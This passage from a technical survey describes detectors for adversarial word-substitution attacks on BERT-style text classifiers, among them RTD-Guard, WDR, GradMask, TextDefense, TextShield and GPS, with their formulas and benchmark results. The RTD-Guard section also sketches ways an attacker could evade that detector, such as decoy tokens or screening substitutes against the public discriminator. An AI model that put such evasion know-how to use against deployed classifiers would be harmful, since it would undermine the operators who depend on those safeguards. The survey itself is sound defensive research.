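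A detector can't apply that test in advance because it would have to run all the queries first. The 2025 version, GradMLMD, uses the victim model's gradients to estimate which words matter and checks only the top 30%, which reduces the queries from 483 to 147. In 43 of 48 tests, F1 either didn't fall or fell by at most 0.5 points. Using one suggestion per word instead of three would reduce the queries to 49, with a slight further loss. More than three suggestions made detection worse, probably because the extra words fit the gaps less well. The savings require white-box access, which MLMD doesn't need.

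### How RTD-Guard works

Zhu and colleagues avoid both the gradients and the long series of queries by using ELECTRA, a language model originally trained to find replaced words. RTD-Guard is named after this task, replaced-token detection.

The training involves two models. The first, the generator, receives a text with about 15% of its tokens hidden and fills the gaps with plausible alternatives. The second, the discriminator, receives the completed text and estimates, for every token, the probability $p_i$ that it is a replacement. Let $r_i$ be 1 if token $i$ really is a replacement and 0 if it isn't. The discriminator learns by minimising

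$$L_{\mathrm{RTD}} = -\sum_i \left[ r_i \log p_i + (1-r_i)\log(1-p_i) \right]$$

averaged over the training texts. If the discriminator gives a real replacement a probability of 0.9, that token adds 0.11 to the loss, and if it gives 0.1, the token adds 2.3. A token counts as original if the generator happens to guess the hidden word correctly. The two models train together on the sum of the generator's own loss and $\lambda L_{\mathrm{RTD}}$, where $\lambda$ is a large weight.

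A word-level attack also replaces a few words with plausible alternatives. The attacker chooses words that matter to the classifier, whereas the training procedure chooses them at random, but both can leave words that fit their surroundings slightly badly. Zhu and colleagues therefore use the published ELECTRA discriminator as it is:

1. Run the discriminator once to get a replacement probability for every token.
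2. Mask the five tokens with the highest probabilities. Call the result $x^m$.
3. Run the victim model on $x$ and $x^m$. Let $c$ be its predicted category for $x$, and $p_c$ its probability for that category.
4. Flag the text if

$$\left(p_c(x) - p_c(x^m)\right)^2 > 0.09$$

The threshold corresponds to a change of more than 30 percentage points in the victim model's confidence.

In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about an email scam. The victim model's label changed from science and technology to world news, with 54% confidence. RTD-Guard masked "hoax", "battalion" and part of "leiter", along with an unaltered "chief" elsewhere in the text. The label then returned to science and technology with 96% confidence, which leaves at most 4% for world news. The squared change in the world news confidence is therefore at least 0.25, well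 above the threshold.

The detector doesn't have to find every altered word. Another attack changed 11 words in a report on an Olympic cycling race, turning "individual time trial" into "capita time experiments". RTD-Guard masked only five of the 11, but this changed the victim model's prediction from science and technology (63% confidence) to sports (98%).

In Zhu and colleagues' tests, RTD-Guard matched or beat most earlier detectors. It needs the victim model's confidence scores, so it wouldn't work with a service that returns only a label.

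### Masking, deleting and model size

Zhu and colleagues also tried other ways to neutralise the five suspicious tokens. The table shows the AUC on AG News.

| Treatment of the five tokens | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask them | 98.4% | 98.3% | 97.8% | 97.5% |
| Replace them with an "unknown" token | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.3% | 96.3% |
| Delete them | 97.6% | 97.4% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
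| Refill them with the generator's predictions | 98.0% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 97.2% |

The choice made a difference of at most 1.3 points, so a defender can delete the tokens if a rented classifier treats a mask marker as ordinary text. Refilling the gaps helped MLMD but not RTD-Guard, perhaps because MLMD masks every word, including those that a clean text depends on.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that finding the right tokens matters more than how the detector neutralises them. The table supports only the part about neutralising, because all four versions act on the same tokens and so don't test how much the choice of tokens matters. A version that masks five random words would show how much the discriminator adds, since random masking alone can undo some attacks.

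ELECTRA comes in three sizes, with 14 million, 110 million and 335 million parameters. At a 10% false positive rate, the smallest detected 90.9% of BAE attacks on AG News, the middle one 97.1% and the largest 98.1%. On Yelp reviews attacked with TextFooler, however, the largest detected slightly fewer than the middle one, 99.1% compared with 99.3%. Using the largest instead of the smallest increased total running time by less than a quarter, so there is little reason to choose the smallest unless memory is limited.

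### Odd words and important words

An alternative to ELECTRA is to mask the words with the largest gradients, meaning those that most affect the victim model's answer. Zhu and colleagues argue that gradients can't distinguish an attacker's words from meaningful ones. The most influential words in an adversarial text are often the attacker's, but in a clean review they are words like "wonderful". Masking several of these removes the opinion the classifier is meant to detect, and the resulting drop in confidence looks like an attack.

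Odd words are supposed to be safer to mask because, according to Zhu and colleagues, the least natural tokens in clean text are usually names, rare entities and connecting words rather than the words that carry the main meaning. When they tested this by masking more words per text, the gradient-based detector's F1 fell, mostly because it flagged more clean texts, while RTD-Guard's F1 stayed stable or improved.

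GradMLMD is evidence that the gradients are not the only problem. It also uses them to select words, yet it detects attacks about as well as checking every word does. It masks one word at a time, so the rest of a clean text keeps its meaning. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that masks one word at a time and leaves the gap blank. Its F1 was on average 5.6 points higher than when the detector masked several high-gradient words together. Much of the problem may therefore come from removing several important words at once. RTD-Guard, however, can remove five words at once without doing much damage to clean text, so it needs only two queries.

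A word can still be both odd and important. A team's name may be the best clue that a news item is about sport, and a critic may sum up a judgement in one unusual word, such as "turgid". Masking such a word causes a false alarm only if the victim model's confidence also changes by more than 30 points. A long review usually contains other evidence for the same label, but a one-line review may not.

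AG News is full of names, and RTD-Guard did well on it, so names alone don't seem to cause many false alarms. But the tests covered only news and review datasets with median text lengths of 44 words or more. They didn't include very short texts like those in SST-2, or writing full of slang, jargon or typing errors.

Odd tokens in clean text can use up masks. In one published example, a news item about an adoption contained "#39;", a leftover computer code for an apostrophe. RTD-Guard placed two of its five masks on the punctuation in that code. The other three covered parts of the attacker's two substitutes, and the masking restored the correct label.

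An attacker could exploit this by adding five strange but harmless tokens, so that all the masks go to them and the real substitutes stay unmasked. The defender could respond by masking more tokens, which RTD-Guard seems to tolerate on clean text.

An attacker could also download the same ELECTRA discriminator, score each substitute with it, and keep only those that stay out of the top five. The good results on BAE don't rule this out. BAE takes its words from a masked language model, much as ELECTRA's generator does, so the discriminator has trained on very similar replacements. Searching for words that this discriminator doesn't flag would be a harder test. Pushing the text further past the decision boundary, which made attacks harder for VoteTRANS to detect, might also make them harder to detect here.

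Zhu and colleagues didn't test any of these attacks. The only limitation they discuss is that the discriminator is language-specific, so the method may fail on multilingual text or in languages without a suitable model. They describe the approach as independent of the victim model, but all their victim models were versions of BERT. They also left out misspellings, reasoning that spell checkers can often filter them.

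### Asking a large language model

A large language model can both point out suspicious words and rewrite the text. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a simpler, earlier rewriting method that masks and refills parts of an incoming text before the victim model classifies it. A later method, DiffuseDef, adds random noise to the classifier's internal representation of the text and removes it in several steps, which requires access to the inside of the classifier.

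In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite AG News texts that TextFooler had attacked. BERT's accuracy was 19.4% without a defence, 34.9% with the mask-and-refill method and 81.3% with GPT-3.5's rewrites. However, the prompt for those rewrites contained the correct label, which a real defender wouldn't know, and asked for a sentence that the classifier would assign to it. When the prompt contained only the altered text and a request to paraphrase it, accuracy was 52.7%, which is a fairer estimate of how well GPT-3.5 could defend the classifier.

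A defender can turn a rewriter into a detector by comparing the victim model's answers before and after the rewrite, as with a spell checker. *Large Language Model Sentinel* (2024) prompts the language model to leave natural text unchanged and to rewrite adversarial text so that the classifier labels it correctly, so a defender could also simply flag any text that the language model changes. This more direct test relies on the language model to recognise an attack, and a model that corrects ordinary typos would raise false alarms.

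Agrawal and colleagues asked language models to restore attacked instructions and included a few examples of successful repairs in the prompt. They tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and the smaller Flan-T5. The table shows the average share of the original accuracy that the attack removed.

| Repair method | DeepWordBug | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| One request to the model | 1.6% | 13.0% |
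| Up to five requests | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Up to five requests, after training on repairs | 3.0% | 7.2% |

One request undid about 79% of the damage from spelling changes but only 25% of that from word swaps. In one example, TextFooler changed "Evaluate the sentiment" to "Estimating the emotion". A model can detect the odd grammar, but "emotion" is a reasonable word there. Repeating the request added little. Training on 2,900 pairs of altered and original texts helped much more with word swaps, but it made spelling repair less effective and brought back the need for adversarial examples.

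GPT-3.5 and this version of Llama 3 are far weaker than the best language models of late 2026, so newer models would probably repair more, but deciding what the writer meant would still be a problem. In *ExplainableGuard* (2025), a language model explains step by step why a text looks suspicious and produces a cleaned version. In one example, it flags "gurl" as a deliberate misspelling of "girl", likely meant to get past child safety filters. In another, it flags "hate" in the last sentence of a text as a substitution meant to reverse the sentiment.

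Both explanations sound plausible, but "gurl" is ordinary slang, and people often end reviews by saying they hated something. If the writer chose the word "hate", removing it would change the opinion they meant to express. An explanation helps a human reviewer see why the model flagged a text, but it doesn't show that anyone altered the text.

The other obstacle is the computation required. The Llama 3 model has about 24 times as many parameters as the largest ELECTRA discriminator, and it generates its answer one token at a time, while ELECTRA scores a whole text in a single pass. Agrawal and colleagues could repair an instruction once and reuse it for thousands of texts, but a service that receives a different text each time would need a new rewrite for each one.

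A smaller model may be enough for some of this work. *Reformulation is All You Need* (2025) presents a system that rewrites texts before a BERT or RoBERTa model classifies them. On SST-2 it outperformed an earlier rewriter called ATINTER, and a version of GPT-2 trained to imitate the system performed about as well.

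## Measuring how the classifier reacts when words are masked

RTD-Guard uses a separate language model to list suspicious words. Another group of detectors gets its evidence from the victim model alone, by masking, deleting or disturbing parts of a text and measuring how much the model's output changes. These detectors don't need a synonym table or a spell checker to find an attack.

These detectors rely on attacked texts usually sitting just past the decision boundary, where small changes can easily flip the classifier's decision. *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) gives one reason why clean texts are more stable. Training reduces the classifier's loss, a measure of its error, on ordinary texts, which tends to move them away from the boundary.

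Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, give the example of a review that calls a film "absolutely the worst trash" and "a sick joke". An attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", which flipped the classifier's label from negative to positive. The table shows the classifier's lead when one word is missing. The lead is its raw score for the label it gave the full text, minus its raw score for the other label. A negative lead means the label has flipped.

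| Missing word | Original review (negative) | Attacked review (positive) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Removing either of the attacker's words makes the classifier label the attacked review negative again. It labels the original review negative even without "worst". Words the attacker didn't change also matter more in the attacked review. Removing "absolutely" reduces the lead by 3.23 there, compared with 0.03 in the original.

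### Scoring every word

Mosca and colleagues turned this into a detector called Word-level Differential Reaction (WDR). It replaces each word in turn with an "unknown" token and calculates

$$\mathrm{WDR}(x_i) = f(x \setminus x_i)_{y^*} - \max_{y \neq y^*} f(x \setminus x_i)_y$$

Here $y^*$ is the label of the full text, $x \setminus x_i$ is the text without word $i$, and $f(\cdot)_y$ is the victim model's raw score, or logit, for category $y$. Despite its name, the measure is the lead $y^*$ has after the word is removed, not the change in that lead. A classifier that returns only probabilities also works, because the difference between two logits equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities.

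WDR sorts the scores by size, pads the list with zeros to a fixed length, and feeds it to XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees. Mosca and colleagues trained XGBoost on 1,500 clean and 1,500 attacked film reviews. They also tried five other kinds of learning program, and all six had F1 scores between 90.4% and 92.4%, so the choice of program matters little. The first three scores in the sorted list influenced the verdict most, which fits the method's premise, since changing two or three words is usually enough to flip a label.

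The next table shows how the detector performed on attacks against DistilBERT. Mosca and colleagues trained it only on PWWS attacks on IMDB reviews and didn't retrain it for the other tests.

| Test | F1 | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, PWWS | 92.1% | 94.2% |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 94.2% | 97.3% |
| IMDB, BAE | 88.0% | 96.3% |
| AG News, PWWS | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| AG News, BAE | 81.0% | 95.4% |
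| Rotten Tomatoes, PWWS | 74.1% | 85.1% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BAE | 68.5% | 82.2% |

WDR performed well against new attacks and when moved from film reviews to news. It did much worse on the short Rotten Tomatoes excerpts, mainly because of false alarms. It must have flagged at least 40% of the clean excerpts to produce the figures in the last row. Removing the one decisive word from a short clean review also changes the label the classifier gives it.

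The detector's threshold is also a compromise between catching attacks and wrongly flagging clean text, which is only partly reflected in F1. On IMDB, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.15 raised the share of attacks caught from 95.2% to 98.4%, but it also raised the share of clean reviews flagged from 10.5% to 17.7%. Mosca and colleagues call the loss in performance small because F1 fell by only about two points.

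WDR needs to query the classifier for every word, and it needs labelled attacks to learn from. Mosca and colleagues designed it for word-level attacks and didn't test it on misspellings, although they expect the idea to work on those to some extent.

### Choosing words by their gradients

Moon, Joty and Chi (2022), in *GradMask*, avoid the long series of queries by using the victim model's gradients to choose which words to mask. Their detector works as follows:

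1. Run the victim model on the text $x$ and record the predicted category $c$ and its probability.
2. For each token $t$, calculate the gradient of the loss for category $c$ with respect to the token's embedding $e_t$, and take its length, $\lVert \nabla_{e_t} L(x, c) \rVert_2$.
3. Mask the tokens with the longest gradients. Call the result $m$.
4. Run the victim model on $m$ and flag the text if the squared change in the probability of $c$ exceeds a threshold, as in RTD-Guard.

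With three masks and a RoBERTa classifier, the squared change averaged 0.60 for attacked IMDB reviews and 0.04 for clean ones. On AG News, the averages were 0.51 and 0.04.

Moon and colleagues also report the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of attacks, which is a strict test. For TextFooler attacks on RoBERTa with IMDB reviews, GradMask flagged 6.7% of clean texts, compared with 86.5% for FGWS, the frequency-based dictionary method. BAE attacks were harder to detect in shorter texts. At that threshold, GradMask flagged 35.2% of clean AG News items and 61.7% of clean SST-2 excerpts. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, which has about 30 words per example, it flagged between 55% and 74% of clean examples, depending on the attack and the test set.

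These results use one, two or three masks, depending on the attack, the dataset and the victim model. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect would have to use a fixed number, which might give somewhat weaker results.

GradMask runs the victim model twice and does one backward pass to compute the gradients. Moon and colleagues compared it with a brute-force version that masks each word separately and uses the largest change in confidence as its score. On 100 pairs of IMDB reviews, GradMask took 14.6 seconds and the brute-force version took 581 seconds.

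The slower version was also less accurate, with an AUC of 62.4% compared with 96.1%. On AG News, its largest squared change averaged 0.41 for clean texts, equivalent to a 64-point change in confidence from one missing word. This is hard to reconcile with the results for WDR, which also masks one word at a time and has an F1 of 93.6% when trained and tested on AG News. The brute-force test was small, but it suggests that the largest change is a poor suspicion score without the other changes, which WDR can also use.

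### Ranking words by the wrong label

An attacker starts with a text that the victim model classifies correctly and changes the words that matter most to the correct label. The defender sees only the altered text and the wrong label, so GradMask and similar detectors rank words by how much they matter to the wrong label. Zhu and colleagues call this mismatch label shift and argue that it severely weakens such detectors.

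Suppose an attacker changes "worst" to "wrost", and the victim model treats the new string as meaningless, so it supports neither label. The model labels the review positive only because a strongly negative word is gone, so masking "wrost" has little effect. Ranking words by their importance to the "positive" label would pick out words that the attacker never changed. Label shift is less of a problem in Mosca and colleagues' example, because "tough" and "silly" both push the classifier towards "positive".

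Another problem with GradMask is that gradient length shows how strongly a word affects the answer but not in which direction. A word the attack left unchanged, such as "trash", can rank high because it counts against the wrong label. Masking it makes the victim model more confident in that label.

The GradMask results suggest that masking words in an attacked text fairly often raises the victim model's confidence. When Moon and colleagues scored IMDB reviews by the plain fall in confidence, the AUC was 71.2%. Squaring the change raised it to 95.5%. Squaring doesn't alter the order of positive numbers, so the improvement must come from texts in which masking raised confidence. The size of the improvement suggests that this happened in roughly a quarter of the attacked reviews.

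GradMask also misses many of the words the attacker altered. With RoBERTa as the victim model, its five highest-ranked tokens included 72% of the altered tokens on IMDB and 49% on AG News. With DistilBERT, they included 48% and 32%. Its AUC for PWWS attacks was still about 94% or higher in all four cases, so masking only some of the altered words can be enough to detect an attack, as with RTD-Guard. Label shift clearly makes the altered words harder to find, but "severely" overstates its effect on detection, at least for texts of this length.

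### The spread of word importance

In Mosca and colleagues' example, even "absolutely" became important after the attack. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use this effect in *TextDefense* to detect attacks without having to find the altered words. They explain that attacks replace the words a classifier has learned to rely on with rare or unknown ones. The classifier then gives more weight to words that have little to do with the task.

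TextDefense deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the predicted label falls. Call this fall $s_i$ for word $i$. The suspicion score is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} |s_i| \log |s_i|$$

Shen and colleagues call $H$ an entropy, but strictly it isn't, because the values $|s_i|$ don't have to sum to 1. Each term is zero when $|s_i|$ is 0 or 1 and largest when it is about 0.37. With natural logarithms, one decisive word with a fall of 0.9 adds only 0.09 to the score, while three words with falls of 0.3 together add 1.08. A clean text tends to score low because either no word matters much or one or two words matter a lot. An attacked text tends to score high because it has many words of moderate importance.

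On Amazon product reviews with a BERT classifier, TextDefense detected TextBugger, TextFooler and PWWS attacks with AUCs between 95.9% and 97.5%. At one threshold, it caught 96% of the attacks and flagged 12% of clean reviews. Its AUCs were lower on abusive Twitter posts, from 83.5% to 93.0%. Shen and colleagues suspect that some attacks on these posts replaced the abusive words with harmless ones, in which case the classifier's new label may have been correct.

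Shen and colleagues describe TextDefense as needing no prior knowledge of attacks, but they set its threshold with 100 attacked texts. They found that the kind of attack made little difference to the threshold, so any convenient attack program should work. Like WDR, TextDefense needs one query per word. They report that a random sample of the words gives nearly the same score, which would reduce the number of queries for long texts.

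In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute classifier, writes a text that fools it, and only then sends the text to the victim model. The text may not lie just past the victim model's decision boundary, so transfer attacks are a useful test of the whole approach. When the substitute was trained on other Amazon reviews, TextDefense's AUC was between 91.1% and 94.0%. When it was trained on Yelp reviews, and so resembled the victim model less, the AUC fell to between 81.3% and 86.3%.

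Detection also depends on the quality of the victim model. TextDefense's average AUC was only 81.4% for a small recurrent network that had learned the IMDB task poorly. Similarly, GradMask worked a little better on IMDB classifiers that were harder to attack.

### Combining several saliency measures

Lingfeng Shen, who worked separately from Lujia Shen's TextDefense team, led a project that uses gradients without masking any words. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextShield*, calculate each word's saliency, meaning its influence on the predicted label, in four ways:

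- Vanilla gradient uses the ordinary gradient of the label's probability with respect to the word's embedding.
- Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive gradients, which support the label.
- Layerwise relevance propagation compares the text with a neutral reference, here an embedding of zeros.
- Integrated gradients add up the gradients along a path from an embedding of zeros to the real word.

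The last of these has the formula

$$R_i = (w_i - w_i') \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_y\big(X,\, w_i' + \alpha (w_i - w_i')\big)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $w_i$ is the word's embedding, $w_i'$ is the embedding of zeros, and $F_y$ is the probability of the predicted label for the text $X$. A single gradient can be close to zero even for an important word, if the classifier is already so confident that a small change makes no difference. Adding up gradients along the path avoids this problem.

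Each list of saliencies goes to its own small recurrent network, which produces a yes-or-no output, and a final layer combines the four outputs. Shen and colleagues trained the networks on thousands of successful attacks. For each test, the training data came from three attack methods other than the one being tested.

TextShield's F1 scores on 12 combinations of attack and dataset ranged from 89.9% to 97.5%. It beat WDR in every comparison, by about three points on average. Shen and colleagues say they took WDR's scores from the WDR paper, but some don't match it. For PWWS attacks on BERT, they list WDR at 89.2% on IMDB and 90.1% on AG News, whereas Mosca and colleagues reported 92.4% and 92.5%. TextShield scored 92.7% and 92.2%, so it has almost no advantage over WDR's originally reported scores in those two cases.

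TextShield can also correct the texts it flags, though this step does use a dictionary. It replaces the highest-saliency words with their most frequent synonyms. On IMDB reviews that TextFooler had attacked, detection and correction together raised BERT's accuracy from 28.0% to 86.5%, but accuracy on clean reviews fell from 92.3% to 88.3%.

### Searching for a nearby rise in loss

Zheng and colleagues disturb the whole text slightly instead of masking individual words. Like the synonym-unaware training of Yang, Liu and He, their detector shifts the word embeddings. It searches for the small move that does most damage to the victim model's answer:

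$$\max_{\lVert x - x_0 \rVert \leq \epsilon} \ell(x, y^*)$$

Here $x_0$ stands for the embeddings of the incoming text, $y^*$ for its predicted label, and $\epsilon$ for the largest change allowed to the embeddings. The loss $\ell$ is high when the model gives $y^*$ a low probability. Zheng and colleagues use the term sharpness for how steeply the loss can rise near the text, and the detector flags texts with high sharpness. For clean texts, small changes to the embeddings tend to make little difference to the loss.

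At each step towards the maximum loss, the detector calculates the gradient and moves the embeddings in the direction that raises the loss, pulling them back if they go too far. It also estimates how much higher the loss could still go, shortens its steps as this gap closes, and stops when the gap reaches a set size. Stopping after a fixed number of steps would leave some texts closer to their maximum than others, which would make the scores hard to compare.

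Without this adjustment, the AUC for BERT-ATTACK fell from 95.4% to 81.1% on SST-2 and from 98.7% to 92.4% on AG News.

At the threshold that caught 95% of PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK attacks on a BERT classifier, the full method flagged 4% to 5% of clean AG News items, 14% to 20% of clean IMDB reviews and 16% to 32% of clean SST-2 excerpts.

TF-adj, the stricter version of TextFooler, was much harder to detect, with an AUC of 72.8% on AG News compared with 98.8% for TextFooler. Zheng and colleagues say that its tighter limits on meaning and grammar make the attacks less detectable. But TF-adj, like TextFooler, stops as soon as the label changes, so distance from the decision boundary can't be the only thing that determines the sharpness around a text.

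The main drawback is the computation, because every step needs its own run and backward pass. A defender must also have access to the victim model's gradients. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes a related detector, UAPAD, that avoids the separate search for each text. UAPAD adds a universal adversarial perturbation, which is designed to disrupt the classifier on many different texts, and compares the results with and without it. This takes two runs per text.

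### Guided Perturbation Sensitivity

All these detectors judge a text by the victim model's scores, its loss or its gradients. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, measure how the model's internal representation moves when a word disappears. GPS, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, works as follows:

1. Run the victim model on the text. Its final layer produces a list of numbers for each token. Average these lists, leaving out special marker tokens, to get the sentence embedding $e$.
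2. Rank the words by importance. The importance $\alpha_k$ of word $k$ is the length of the gradient of the loss for the predicted label, added up over the word's fragments.
3. Mask the 20 most important words one at a time, and calculate a new sentence embedding $\tilde{e}_k$ each time.
4. Measure how far the embedding turned:

$$s_k = 1 - \frac{e \cdot \tilde{e}_k}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert \tilde{e}_k \rVert}$$

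5. Write down the pair $(s_k, \alpha_k)$ for every word in its original order, with zeros for words outside the top 20.
6. Feed this sequence to a small recurrent network that reads it in both directions and labels the text clean or adversarial.

The fraction in step 4 is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, so $s_k$ is 0 if masking the word leaves the embedding's direction unchanged. The recurrent network has 257,154 parameters, about 0.2% as many as a RoBERTa classifier. It was trained on 5,000 texts, half of them attacked.

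Tuck and Verma tested GPS on three datasets, three attacks and two victim models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The average sensitivity was 0.028 for attacked texts and 0.014 for clean ones, corresponding to angles of about 13.6 and 9.6 degrees. Attacked texts had higher sensitivity than clean ones in 88.9% of the experiments.

Tuck and Verma interpret this as a sign that the attacker's words are unusually sensitive to masking. But attacked texts were on average 1.93 times as sensitive as clean ones with the gradient ranking, and almost as sensitive, at 1.88 times, when random words were masked. An attack therefore seems to make the whole sentence embedding less stable, not just the part that depends on the altered words. Tuck and Verma also write that the instability doesn't depend on how the words are ranked, which fits this interpretation better than their first one.

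Ranking still greatly affected the final accuracy. The table averages the results over the three datasets and two victim models. Tuck and Verma rebuilt TextShield from its description because its official code was unavailable.

| Attack | GPS, gradient ranking | GPS, random words | TextShield | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 83.2% | 71.0% | 81.0% | 85.1% |
| TextFooler | 89.4% | 78.3% | 86.1% | 87.0% |
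| DeepWordBug | 92.9% | 83.4% | 85.4% | 84.9% |

Masking random words lowers GPS's accuracy by about 11 points overall. However, the random version also gives every chosen word an importance of 1, so the recurrent network loses the information in the real importance scores, which may account for part of the drop. Masking random words but keeping their gradient scores would separate the two effects.

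GPS was the most accurate of the three detectors on all six DeepWordBug tests. On every BERT-ATTACK test, either TextShield or the sharpness method beat it, though only by a tenth of a point on AG News. GPS averaged 88.5% accuracy overall, consistent with the summary's claim of more than 85%, but five of its 18 results were below 85%, all on BERT-ATTACK. The lowest was 75.5%, on IMDB with DeBERTa.

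Tuck and Verma also checked whether each way of ranking words put the altered ones near the top. For texts with up to six altered words, the gradient ranking placed more than 80% of them in its top 20, even though it ranks by the wrong label. This is further evidence that label shift is less damaging than Zhu and colleagues suggest. Rankings that found more altered words also gave more accurate detectors for the two word-level attacks, but not for DeepWordBug. On IMDB, masking random words was enough to detect about 93% of DeepWordBug texts correctly, perhaps because misspellings break into odd fragments that disturb the whole embedding.

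### How well GPS transfers, and how many words it needs

A detector trained on labelled attacks may learn patterns specific to those attacks. GPS transferred fairly well between datasets. After training on Yelp, its F1 was 88.3% on Yelp and 87.8% on IMDB. When it was trained on IMDB instead, F1 fell from 90.2% on IMDB to 85.5% on Yelp. Changing the victim model from RoBERTa to DeBERTa lowered F1 from 88.6% to 82.7%.

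Changing the attack could hurt detection much more. A version trained on DeepWordBug had an F1 of 94.3% on that attack and 87.5% on TextFooler, but only 64.9% on BERT-ATTACK. Flagging every text would have scored 66.7% if half the test texts were adversarial. TextShield fell from 83.1% to 72.9% with the same change. The sharpness method stayed at about 84%, probably because it learns only a threshold and a few search settings from attacked texts.

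The opposite order worked much better. A version of GPS trained on BERT-ATTACK scored 84.4% on that attack, 87.5% on TextFooler and 86.2% on DeepWordBug. Tuck and Verma conclude that detectors generalize better from strong attacks to weaker ones than the reverse. A defender who can collect only one kind of attack should therefore choose one whose replacements fit their context rather than one that misspells words.

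GPS needs far fewer than 20 masks. In tests with BERT-ATTACK and RoBERTa, masking five words preserved more than 98% of the performance achieved with 50, and the difference in F1 was less than 0.015. This makes sense if the whole embedding is unstable, because a few measurements would then show it. GPS took 28 to 249 seconds, depending on the dataset and the number of masks, compared with 51 to 86 seconds for the sharpness method and 111 to 233 for TextShield.

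### Access, attacked texts and queries

The table shows what each method needs to check a 161-word film review. A backward pass usually takes more computation than an ordinary run.

| Method | Access to the victim model | Attacked texts needed | Runs per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| WDR | Scores only | 1,500, for training | 162 |
| TextDefense | Scores only | About 100, for the threshold | 162, fewer with sampling |
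| GradMask | Gradients | None for training | 2, plus a backward pass |
| TextShield | Gradients | 2,000 per category, for training | Several backward passes |
| Sharpness | Gradients | Some, for the threshold and search settings | One run and one backward pass per step |
| GPS | Gradients and final-layer values | 2,500, for training | 21, plus a backward pass |

With five masks, GPS would need six runs and a backward pass. Tuck and Verma suggest that a defender without access to the gradients could rank the words with a substitute model. The defender would still need access to the inside of the victim model to get the sentence embeddings.

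Of these methods, a company that rents its classifier could use only WDR or TextDefense, and would pay for a query per word. A company that runs its own classifier can use GradMask at a fraction of the cost. It can set the threshold using only clean texts, by choosing how many false alarms to accept, but it would need to test the detector on some attacks to learn how many it catches.

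## Unusual internal representations and uncertain predictions

GPS, the last detector in the previous section, measures how masking words changes a text's internal representation. A simpler test uses only the representation of the unmasked text. A classifier built on BERT turns each text into a vector of 768 numbers, and its final layer uses that vector to calculate a score for each category. A defender can record the vectors of many clean texts and flag any incoming text whose vector lies where clean ones are rare.

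### Measuring distance from clean texts

The simplest version fits a Gaussian, the multidimensional form of the bell curve, to each category. For category $k$, the defender calculates the average vector $\mu_k$ of the clean training texts and their covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a text with vector $z$ is

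$$D_k^2(z) = (z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1} (z-\mu_k)$$

The density of clean texts at $z$ is proportional to $\exp(-D_k^2/2)$, so a large distance means that few clean texts lie nearby.

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Then

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

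Text A is at (1, 1) and text B at (1, −1), so both are 1.41 units from the average in a straight line. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are very different:

$$D^2(A) = \frac{1+1-1.6}{0.36} \approx 1.1 \qquad D^2(B) = \frac{1+1+1.6}{0.36} = 10$$

In clean texts, the two numbers usually rise and fall together, but B breaks this pattern. The density at A is about 85 times the density at B. If clean texts follow this Gaussian, a threshold of 4.6 flags 10% of them, and it also flags B.

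### Robust Density Estimation

Yoo and colleagues found two problems when they applied this method, which came from image classification, to BERT and RoBERTa. The first is that many of the 768 numbers are redundant, so clean texts hardly vary in some directions, with variances as small as $10^{-12}$. The distance formula divides the squared difference in each direction by the variance in that direction, so a difference of 0.001 where the variance is $10^{-12}$ adds a million to $D^2$. Rounding errors and other meaningless differences can then outweigh real signs of an attack.

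Outliers in the training data cause the other problem. A few texts far from the rest of their category pull the average towards them and distort the estimated spread. Robust Density Estimation (RDE) deals with both problems:

1. Run the victim model on its training texts and collect their vectors.
2. Compress each vector to 100 numbers with kernel PCA. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and the kernel version can also capture curved patterns. This removes the nearly constant directions.
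3. For each category, look for the subset of slightly more than half the texts whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant reflects the volume the texts occupy, so this leaves out the outliers. Calculate the average and covariance from the subset.
4. Compress the vector of an incoming text in the same way, and calculate its density under the Gaussian for the category the victim model predicted. Flag the text if the density is too low.

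Statisticians call the method in step 3 Minimum Covariance Determinant. Checking every subset would be impossible, so RDE uses a faster, approximate search. Fitting the whole detector takes about 25 seconds and requires no attacked texts.

Kernel PCA usually helped most. For TextFooler attacks against BERT on SST-2, the plain Gaussian detected 33.3% at a 10% false positive rate. Kernel PCA raised this to 61.3%, and also removing outliers raised it to 66.1%. Removing outliers helped more for BAE attacks against RoBERTa on AG News, raising detection from 77.8% to 89.3%, but it made results slightly worse in a few other AG News tests.

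### Comparing a text with its neighbours

A Gaussian assumes that each category forms a single oval cloud. Liu, Dras and Zhang (2022), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations*, avoid this assumption by comparing each text with its nearest neighbours. They adapted a measure from image classification called local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). If $r_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from $k$ neighbours is

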